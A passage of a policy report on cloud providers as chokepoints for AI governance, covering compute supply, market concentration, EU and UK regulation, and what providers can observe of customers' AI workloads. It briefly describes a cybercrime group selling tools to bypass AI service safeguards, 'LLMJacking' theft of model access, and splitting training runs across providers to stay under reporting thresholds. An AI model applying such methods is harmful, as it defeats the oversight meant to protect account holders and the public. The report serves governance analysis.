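# Cloud providers as chokepoints for AI governance, and industry forums for detecting misuse

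## How AI developers obtain computing power and where misuse can occur

Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest, and newer firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda specialise in renting out the chips that AI needs. Most companies that develop AI rent at least part of their computing power, because building their own data centres would be very expensive up front. A provider knows who pays for its machines and something about how they are used, and it can cut a customer off. Researchers and some governments have therefore proposed that cloud providers check who their AI customers are, keep records of heavy use and refuse service to those who break the rules. A related proposal is that an industry body, such as the Cloud Security Alliance (a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud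 computing), should host shared work on detecting misuse of AI. How well either idea can work depends on how developers get their computing power and on the type of misuse.

### Compute and the machines that supply it

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers usually count it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Training produces a model by repeatedly making predictions about a huge body of data, measuring the errors, and adjusting the model's parameters (billions of numbers, also known as weights) to reduce those errors. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes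 the deals made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to unexpected demand for its coding and office tools. Much of that demand is for inference.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reported that the compute used to train leading models had grown about 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because of scaling laws, which hold that a model's score on its training task, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably as training compute rises. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. In 2023, a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, more than had been used to train any model at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

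AI developers use chips called accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A general-purpose processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that an accelerator has many simpler cores, each of which can apply one arithmetic operation to a whole array of numbers in a single step. This suits AI models, whose computation is largely matrix multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip has become a standard unit for measuring computing capacity, and the research group Epoch AI states the capacity of data centres in "H100 equivalents".

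A hundred chips are too few to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip roughly 8,000 years, while 30,000 chips would take a little over three months. The chips would have to work as one machine, each handling a share of the model or the data. They exchange results at every step before the next can begin, so a slow connection leaves them idle. Large training runs therefore need very fast links between servers, and Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such runs required chips in the same physical place. Inference is less demanding because separate requests can go to separate groups of chips in different cities.

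According to Epoch AI, the leading data centres in mid-2024 held about 100,000 H100 equivalents, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its estimates for whole companies are much higher, at about 1.7 million for OpenAI, based on the company's disclosed electric power capacity, and probably over a million for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Accelerators reach AI developers through a long supply chain. Nvidia and a few other companies design them. Specialised factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, make them with equipment that in some cases only one company in the world can build. Cloud providers and other owners install the chips in data centres with the power, cooling and networking they need. Developers train and run models there, and businesses and the public use the results. A handful of firms, often just one, dominate several of the early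 steps, and the data-centre step is also concentrated, though less so. Heim, Fist and colleagues call any firm at the data-centre step a "compute provider", including one that mainly supplies itself. They give Meta as an example of a compute provider that is not a cloud provider.

### Four ways to obtain compute

A developer that owns its data centres needs no contract for compute and runs its models itself. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all own large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Google's and Meta's parent companies together hold roughly a third of the world's AI compute. They divide it among frontier models, cloud customers and other internal uses. The owner of a site does not always use it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

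In infrastructure rental, the developer contracts with a cloud provider and runs its own software, including the model, on the provider's machines. The provider typically divides its servers into virtual machines and keeps a layer of its own software underneath them. Some customers instead rent a whole physical server, known as "bare metal", and are responsible for all the software on it, while the provider still controls the network. Rentals range from a single accelerator that a student can rent by the hour to multibillion-dollar contracts. Anthropic agreed to a six-year, $35 billion deal with Lambda, according to *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (Hürriyet Daily News), and a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a provider that had only just launched, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026).

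With a managed model service, the cloud provider runs the model and contracts with the customer, who sends requests and receives answers but has no access to the machine. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS copies a developer's model into accounts that AWS alone owns and operates, so the developer cannot see customers' requests or the logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and others also sell access to their models directly. In that case the developer hosts the model, often on rented machines, and the cloud provider has no contract with the person sending the requests.

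The location of the machines does not determine who runs the model. In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could have Claude in their own data centres. The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. In terms of who is in charge, this is still a managed model service.

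The remaining route is through a reseller, which has one contract with the customer and another with the cloud provider. The customer runs the model if the reseller supplies raw machines, and the provider runs it if the reseller supplies access to a hosted model. In both cases, the provider may know who the reseller is but not who its customers are. Account information and model use are also split between companies, though less severely, on Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, where AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic runs the model and processes requests. Linking an account to its use is harder across a chain of small resellers in several countries than between two large firms with a contract.

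When a developer gets its computing power from an outside company, a government can ask that company to do part of the regulator's work. Scholars of regulation call a private firm in this position a "regulatory intermediary", and the idea is much older than AI. International standards against money laundering require banks to verify their customers, keep records and act to stop illicit flows of money. Aviation rules require airlines to maintain security plans, keep records on passengers, check their identity and deny boarding in specified cases. Heim and colleagues propose a similar position for compute providers, which would secure models against theft, keep records of use, verify who customers are and what they are doing, and enforce rules by restricting access. They add that far fewer companies can supply frontier-scale compute than can run a bank, which ought to make the job easier. The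 analogy is weakest for developers that own their data centres, because they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues liken this to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest direct inspection or protection for whistleblowers instead.

### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse means using AI or rented compute to cause serious harm, or in ways that break the law or the provider's terms. It includes activities that have little in common technically and do not all go through the same company.

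One form of misuse is sending harmful requests to a model that somebody else hosts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, tracked as Storm-2139, in which some members built tools to bypass the safeguards on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and others adapted those tools and sold them in tiers. Customers used the tools to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The host of a model can set terms of use and screen for violations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for their inputs and outputs and that AWS may run automated checks.

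Storm-2139's members also used stolen accounts, which they entered with customers' credentials found exposed in public sources. Account theft still deserves separate treatment from harmful use, because a thief may ask the model for nothing worse than ordinary code, and the first victim is then whoever pays the bill. Security firms call the theft of access to large language models (LLMs) "LLMJacking", and Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's security business. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, describes how the thefts usually proceed. The intruder obtains an API key (a secret string that identifies a paying account to the service) or another cloud credential, widens its permissions, looks for further credentials, and resells the access through gateways known as "LLM mixers". In some incidents,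 fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, reports that one mixer offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, against $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan, and that an actor linked to it made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

Thieves also target computing power outside managed services. Mandiant's list of their methods includes using a stolen login to start GPU machines on the victim's account. They also attack AI systems that organisations run for themselves. Researchers at Pillar Security set up decoy systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions against them between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three kinds of self-run AI software and found attackers trying to steal credentials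 and make money from the computing power.

People can misuse an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, by running it on rented machines without going through a company that hosts the model. A fraudster could download one, train it a little further so that it stops refusing requests, rent a server with eight accelerators, and have it write thousands of personalised scam messages a day. The model's developer has no part in this after the download and cannot take the model back. The cloud provider is the only company left that could step in, but to the provider this looks like many thousands of other small rentals. Heim and colleagues deliberately leave such customers out of their proposals, which target the few companies working at frontier scale, partly to spare everybody else the intrusion.

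Finally, training a dangerous or prohibited model is itself a misuse of compute, even before anyone uses the model. Heim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a developer that trains a frontier model without a legally required licence. Such a run needs tens of thousands of linked chips and is hard to hide. Smaller runs are easier to hide and can still produce capable specialised models. In their essay on governing compute, Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outperformed human experts after fewer than 10²³ training operations. Under the assumptions used above for the H100, 64 chips could perform that many operations in about six weeks. AlphaFold 2 is benign, but a specialised model with dangerous abilities might need no more compute. A rule strict enough to catch such a model by the amount of training compute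 alone would also catch a great deal of harmless research.

The table shows how the four kinds of misuse relate to the four ways of obtaining compute and identifies the intermediaries between the misuser and the hardware.

| Kind of misuse | Owned data centre | Infrastructure rental | Managed model service | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model for harm | Possible if the owner offers its model to others; the owner is the host | Possible if the renting developer offers its model to others; the developer is the host and the cloud provider is its landlord | The typical case; the cloud provider is the host | Possible; the requests reach the host under the reseller's account |
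| Using stolen accounts | The thief breaks into the owner's systems or takes a user's key | The thief starts machines at the victim's expense | The typical case; the thief sends requests at the victim's expense | The thief takes a reseller's credentials, or poses as a reseller and sells stolen access |
| Running an open-weight model on rented machines for harm | Involves no rental; the same act on owned machines leaves no provider to intervene | The typical case; only the cloud provider stands in between | Becomes misuse of a hosted model, because the provider runs it | Possible; the cloud provider may know only the reseller |
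| Training a dangerous or prohibited model | Possible; no outside company stands in between | The main route for a developer without data centres; the cloud provider stands in between | Largely limited to adapting models that the provider already hosts | Possible, more easily for small runs than for frontier ones |

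## Concentration in cloud computing and what makes a provider a chokepoint

Oversight through cloud providers works only if the customers they turn away have trouble finding a replacement, so the same provider can be a chokepoint for some customers and not for others. Someone who wants a single accelerator for an evening can choose among dozens of sellers, but a developer that wants a hundred thousand linked accelerators next month may find that nobody has them available.

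### Chokepoints, market shares and gatekeepers

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain controlled by a few firms that can observe what passes through or block it, and that others can bypass only with great expense, long delays or a large loss of quality. The Dutch company ASML is a clear example from further up the AI supply chain. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes it as the only maker of the lithography machines essential for the most advanced chips. A chip factory that ASML refuses to supply cannot buy equivalent machines elsewhere, though ASML sees very little of how the chips are later used.

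A large market share is not enough to make a provider a chokepoint. A chain that sells 40% of a city's bread can't stop anyone from buying bread as long as other shops sell it too. An intermediary, meaning any firm that stands between two others, may also lack power. A small reseller of GPU time can watch its customers and turn them away, but they will soon find another reseller. In the European Union, "gatekeeper" is a legal status that the European Commission gives to very large digital platforms to protect competition. A company can meet all the tests for it, which concern size, reach and staying power, without being able to tell what its customers are doing.

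In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks of finance and communication grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from its traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after heavy US pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with an EU regulation.

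The power to monitor activity can exist separately from the power to cut off access. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could collect a great deal of internet traffic from companies on its soil but had no comparable legal means of cutting other countries off. They use "chokepoint" only for the power to cut off access, which is narrower than the definition above. A cloud provider that rents out whole physical servers is in the opposite position, since it can disconnect any of them but knows little about the software they run.

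Their theory fits the cloud less well in one respect. Banks joined SWIFT because other banks had already joined, and each new member made it harder to leave. An AI developer gains little from having other AI developers at the same provider. Large cloud providers owe their position mainly to cost and scarce inputs. A newcomer with enough money and chips can therefore compete with them, as several have.

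### How concentrated the market is

Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, publishes the most widely quoted market shares. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives its figures for the third quarter of 2026, when businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services, 55% more than a year earlier. AWS had 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%.

Competition authorities often summarize such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones, as the calculation from Synergy's shares shows.

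| Firms | Share of each | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle, Alibaba | 4% | 2 × 16 = 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Twelve firms, including OpenAI, Huawei and IBM | about 1% | 12 × 1 = 12 |
| All remaining firms (10% in total) | under 1% | between 0 and 10 |
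| Total | | 1,358 to 1,368 |

A market of about seven equal firms would score about the same. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as "highly concentrated" above 1,800, so by this test the world cloud market is only moderately concentrated. Synergy rounds its shares to whole percentages, which could shift the total by up to about 90 points either way, not enough to bring it to 1,800.

Concentration has also fallen recently. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three leaders' combined share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen back to 61%. The three now contribute 1,293 points to the index, down from 1,410 a year earlier, mostly because AWS, the largest, lost three percentage points while Google gained three.

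The choice of market affects the index more than the rounding does. Most customers of Alibaba or China Telecom are in China, and a US developer would not normally consider either. Removing the seven Chinese firms and scaling up the other shares to fill the gap raises the index to about 1,650.

General cloud revenue is a poor measure of AI compute because it includes storage, databases and ordinary processors. Salesforce, Snowflake and SAP are all on Synergy's list, and no developer would train a frontier model on their services. Total cloud revenue also obscures how quickly spending on accelerators is growing. The US cloud market grew by 27% in the third quarter of 2025, while worldwide revenue from rented GPUs was growing by more than 200% a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. A firm with a small share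 of the cloud market can therefore be a major provider of AI compute. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reported that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in the two years to the end of 2025. That was still barely over 1% of all cloud spending.

Revenue also leaves out the compute that companies keep for themselves. Meta is missing from Synergy's list, although Meta and Google's parent company together hold roughly a third of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI are on the list, presumably because they sell access to models, but they rent much of their hardware from other firms on it. If Synergy counts both what a business pays Anthropic and what Anthropic pays AWS, it counts the same machines twice. Prices also vary, since a developer that signs for six years pays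 less per chip than a student renting by the hour. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips are a better measure, but they do not separate chips for rent from chips the owner uses.

### Why so few firms supply compute at the largest scale

Money is the most obvious barrier. An H100 chip typically cost $30,000 when it was new, so 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, before paying for servers, networking or a building. The owner has to earn this back within a few years, before newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can pay from the profits of their other businesses. A smaller company usually has to borrow, and lenders want a signed contract with a large customer first.

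Money does not guarantee access to chips. Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories, and demand for its chips has often exceeded supply. Buyers that place large orders well in advance do better in a shortage. Google and Amazon are less exposed to shortages of Nvidia chips because they design their own accelerators, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Designing a chip is worthwhile only for a company that will install it in huge numbers, so this option further benefits firms that are already big. Nvidia has reason to avoid depending on a few giant buyers that are also designing rival chips, and it has invested in several specialised AI clouds, including CoreWeave and Lambda.

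Power is slower to obtain than either. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 100,000 of them at one site need around 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A new grid connection of that size can take years, so a company that already has land and a connection can sell compute long before a competitor that has just applied for one.

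Scale also lowers the cost of each hour of computing. A provider with thousands of customers can let one use machines that another has left idle, and it needs fewer engineers and security staff per machine.

Lock-in, the cost of leaving a provider, keeps customers from switching. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) gives the example of an online shop that stores product photographs in the cloud. Each upload starts a small program that makes thumbnails and updates the catalogue. The owner can copy every photograph to another provider, but the shop will not work properly there until the new storage can trigger the program, the program has the right permissions, and failed jobs are handled. AWS and Azure use different formats for the messages that connect these parts. The EU's Data Act bans providers from charging for switching after 12 January 2027, including for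 moving the data out, but customers will still have to pay engineers to rebuild the connections.

A frontier developer, by contrast, rents raw machines and runs mostly its own software, so it uses few of the features that make it hard for the shop to switch providers. Moving the model is easy, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each come to two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in about half an hour. It is much harder to find tens of thousands of available, linked accelerators elsewhere. If the new site uses a different type of chip, engineers must also adapt and tune the code, which can take months. Switching is hard for such a developer mostly because accelerators are scarce, and it would get easier if supply caught up with demand.

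### What European and British regulators found

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the first time it had applied the law to cloud services. It had opened its investigations in November 2025 and given the companies its preliminary view in June 2026. The Dutch competition authority took part in a joint team (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*).

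*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that a company normally becomes a gatekeeper by crossing numerical thresholds. It needs either an annual turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Cloud services had not been designated under these thresholds because they sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore used another route the law allows, an investigation of the service's actual position in the market.

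The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the two services are the largest in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Many businesses, in fields from travel to healthcare, depend on them to reach consumers. The Commission also found that their broad range of services creates strong dependence, that proprietary technical features make switching difficult, and that heavy investment in AI services further strengthens their position.

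Both companies now have six months to comply. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they may not use information from the services they host to compete with their customers, or impose disproportionate conditions on customers who want to leave. Kirkwood adds that they must let customers move data continuously and in real time, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. She also notes that few of the law's other articles were written with cloud computing in mind. The Commission is separately investigating whether the DMA suits the sector.

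*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft has criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud. Faisal reports in more detail that Amazon calls the decision wrong in fact and in law, and says it could deter investment in infrastructure, delay European access to cloud and AI services, and raise costs. These are mostly predictions about the effects of regulation, and even if correct, they would not show that customers can switch easily. Microsoft's objection has some support. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, against 48% for Azure, and Azure's market share slipped while Google's rose. Google also owns far more AI compute than its cloud revenue would suggest. But the legal test concerns an entrenched position, and fast recent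 growth from third place is weak evidence of one.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had reached similar conclusions in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation*, which ended in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each took between 30% and 40% of UK customers' spending on infrastructure services, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Technical incompatibilities and fees for moving data out made switching harder. Microsoft's licensing terms also made some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds. The authority recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", a UK designation that lets it impose rules on a particular firm. Two shares of 30% to 40% add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the index by themselves, so the UK market, unlike the world market, is highly concentrated.

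Both regulators were studying ordinary business customers, and there is strong evidence that substitutes are costly for them. Kirkwood describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that disrupted government services, hospitals, schools and police for two days, which suggests that few of them had a working alternative. The evidence also applies to businesses that have built their products around a provider's managed model service, but much less to developers that rent raw accelerators. Neither inquiry was about detecting misuse. Both regulators want to make switching easier, which would also help a customer whom a provider has refused.

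### Ties between providers and AI developers

Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that much frontier development takes place within Google, Microsoft and Amazon or under "compute partnerships" between them and leading developers. Early on, each cloud company partnered with a different developer, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic (in which Google also invested). The partnerships have since come to overlap. The table lists major ties that the companies announced or news organisations reported, with the sums given at the time.

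| Provider | Leading developers it supplies | Investment ties | Its own competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Anthropic; OpenAI ($38 billion over seven years, November 2025) | $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024; up to $50 billion in OpenAI, agreed in February 2026 | Nova |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI ($250 billion commitment, October 2025); Anthropic ($30 billion, November 2025) | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion in Anthropic, agreed in November 2025 | MAI |
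| Google Cloud | Anthropic (up to a million TPUs, October 2025); OpenAI | About $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025 | Gemini |
| Oracle | OpenAI (reportedly $300 billion over about five years, 2025) | Partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture | None at the frontier |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI (up to $22.4 billion, 2025); Meta (up to $14.2 billion, 2025) | OpenAI received shares in CoreWeave in 2025 | None |

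SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is likewise both a supplier and a rival of Anthropic.

A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer can gain influence and information beyond what the rental contract gives it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the early deals. The cloud companies had received shares or claims on revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own cloud, and some agreements gave the investor access to sensitive technical and business information. An investor may therefore learn things about a developer's work that a provider that only rents out computing power would not, but it is also likely to want the developer to succeed, which would make it a less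 neutral overseer.

### Customers with somewhere else to go

A cloud provider can quickly lose its leverage over an AI developer, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then kept a right of first refusal over new capacity until October. OpenAI signed with AWS within a week of Microsoft giving up that right. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has signed with the smaller providers Lambda and Volta, and runs its models on three families of chip.

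If a developer spreads its compute evenly over five providers and one refuses to continue, the developer loses a fifth of its capacity. It can send its users' requests to the other four, perhaps with slower service. A training run at the lost site is harder to move, because it needs one large block of linked chips and the other providers have probably committed theirs to other customers. The run could plausibly be delayed by weeks or months. One provider can disrupt the developer, but stopping the developer would require the other four to refuse too, or a law that binds them all. Monitoring is also weaker, because each provider sees only a fifth of the developer's activity.

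Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have their own data centres, so no cloud provider can refuse them service. Any chokepoints they face are further up the supply chain, in chips, chipmaking equipment and electricity. Other developers are moving in the same direction. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centres built for its own use with Fluidstack, a specialised AI cloud. Such arrangements are hard to classify because an outside company may still operate the site, and what that company can see or switch off depends on the contract.

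Specialised AI clouds weaken the chokepoint by increasing the number of firms that control it. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Synergy's latest figures, lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing second-tier providers and reports that their rise is eroding the established providers' position. Barriers to entry are evidently lower for a company that starts with a large customer, as the newly launched Volta did with Anthropic.

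The newcomers are not fully independent of larger companies. Most buy from Nvidia, which could in principle make supply conditional on how the newcomers treat their customers. Some also rely on the largest providers for business. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share-offering prospectus. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many new entrants would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation. Still, for now, a customer refused by the three largest providers has more alternatives than it had in 2023.

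The largest customers can gain leverage over their providers. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That equals about 16 months of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure at the third-quarter rate. The money is due over many years and to many suppliers, but some of those suppliers are small. Lambda's $35 billion contract is worth almost $6 billion a year, and a provider that has borrowed to build for one customer may not survive cutting it off. The customer is also bound, because it may have to pay whether or not it uses the machines. Since each side can badly hurt the other, the provider has strong commercial reasons not to disconnect the developer, even though it keeps the technical power to do so.

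Customers who rent eight accelerators to run an open-weight model are at the other end of the market. A refusal by any one provider does them little harm, because hundreds of firms sell capacity on that scale and lock-in barely affects a job that one person can set up in an afternoon. The claim that cloud providers are a chokepoint is strongest for a developer between these extremes, one that needs tens of thousands of linked chips within months, has no data centres of its own, and is not important enough for its provider to fear losing it. This could be a new company attempting its first frontier model or a group trying to train a prohibited one.

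### Where the machines are

Governments can use a chokepoint only if they have authority over it, so Farrell and Newman's point about legal control of hubs applies here too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues start from the idea that a state can most easily impose rules on machines in its own territory, because other states may contest its orders about machines abroad. In October 2023 they took a census of the "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres in one area) of six large providers: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them at large cloud providers.

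They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of these regions, with 27 in China, 22 in the United States, and 52 in all other countries together. Newer chips were much more concentrated. The H100, then the most powerful, was available in eight US regions and one in the Netherlands. The A100, from 2020, was available in 18 US regions, nine in China, and 21 in 15 other countries and territories. Thirteen countries had nothing newer than the V100, from 2017, and nine had cloud regions without any of these GPUs.

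Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with hardware suited to training the "Compute North", those with hardware more useful for inference the "Compute South", and those with no public cloud AI compute "Compute Deserts". US export controls explain much of China's position, but not why Brazil or Indonesia had only old chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach the United States first, where Nvidia is based, and that early local demand combined with economies of scale keeps investment in the same places.

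The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen H100s was treated the same as one with thousands. Providers keep the quantities secret. The experts thought US regions generally had more chips, so including quantities would probably have made the US lead look larger. The count also left out Google's TPUs, specialised AI clouds and private data centres.

The distribution of AI computing has changed since 2023. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in the census, none of which had GPUs. In May 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Emirati company G42 and others announced a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, enough for roughly 700,000 H100s at the power figures used above. The site is in the UAE, but its Nvidia chips needed US export licences, and Oracle and OpenAI are American companies. The Emirati and US governments therefore both have some control over the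 machines, whereas a country whose developers rent machines from abroad has none.

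## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' AI work

A cloud provider always knows how many machines a customer has rented and for how long, because it bills for them. How much more it can see depends mainly on the service. On rented machines, it can measure the amount of work fairly well but has to guess at the purpose. On a managed model service, it can screen every request, and since June 2026 customers who want certain highly capable models have generally had to let somebody store their requests for up to 30 days.

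### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the information providers could use into five layers. They read the privacy policies of six providers, from AWS to the much smaller Fluidstack, and held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
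| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP address, device, times of access | Yes | Who the customer claims to be and where its staff log in | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of machines, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Cluster signals | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Which machines are working together, and roughly on what type of task | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
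| Node signals (from inside one server) | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers do | How much computation took place, and of what type | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, model settings | No | What the customer is actually doing | Not applicable while providers do not look |

Suppose a company that calls itself a weather forecaster rents 10,000 accelerators for three months. The provider has the customer's name, bank account and some login locations, which a determined customer can fake unless somebody checks them. Billing records are far harder to fake, since nobody can use a machine that the provider has not allocated. They show that the customer ordered fast links between the accelerators, and an order like this at such a scale is odd for a weather forecaster. The cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a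 second, and the servers exchange a lot of data after each burst of work, as they do when many chips train one model. Readings from inside the servers show the cores doing low-precision matrix multiplication almost constantly, whereas a traditional weather simulation uses mostly high-precision arithmetic.

By now the provider can be fairly sure that its customer is training a large AI model, but it can't tell what the model is for. Some AI models forecast the weather, so the customer may be telling the truth, or it may be training a language model or a system that designs proteins. The code and training data would show which, but providers normally look at these only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data an unacceptable way to check. They also warn that very detailed readings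 from inside a server could reveal something about the customer's data.

What a provider can see also depends on the type of rental. A customer who rents a bare-metal server controls the operating system, which would normally report how busy the accelerators are. The provider may have to rely on measurements from outside the server, such as power use and network traffic.

### Estimating how much compute a customer has used

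Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed on a cluster. In the simplest method, which needs only billing data, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer had them, and the fraction of peak speed that such chips usually achieve. Without that last factor, the result is an upper limit, because chips cannot run faster than their peak speed.

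A provider with access to more signals can measure how much computation a customer performs instead of assuming it. Accelerators have built-in counters of the instructions they execute, and the flow of data in and out of their memory gives another estimate. Power draw also helps, but it does not rise in proportion to the operations performed, so engineers have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Traffic between servers shows which ones are working on the same job, and traffic leaving the cluster can reveal that machines elsewhere are taking part.

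A worked illustration, with invented figures, shows what this can and can't catch. A developer rents 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 90 days and achieves 40% of that peak:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A developer that uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations at one cloud provider stays under a third of 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in the US executive order of 2023. If it does the same at four providers, it uses about 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations in total and passes the threshold, but no provider has a record of more than 3.1 × 10²⁵.

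The total alone doesn't show that anyone has broken a rule about large training runs. The developer may have trained four unrelated models, each well below the threshold, or one model in four stages, moving the half-trained parameters from one provider to the next. Each provider's records could look much the same in either case.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total. In the illustration, each provider would measure 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would add up to more than 10²⁶ operations in a year. A provider could therefore report any customer whose rate would take it past the threshold within a year, even if the customer left after 90 days. But this rule would also flag companies running many small, unrelated jobs. Providers could also pool their records, but that raises other problems.

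The same paper argues that splitting a run is impractical because each new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last, and a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. That holds for a run ten times the threshold, but a run only slightly above it, like the one in the illustration, could be split between two providers. More firms also rent out large clusters now than in 2024, when Heim and colleagues wrote the paper.

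### Recognising the type of work

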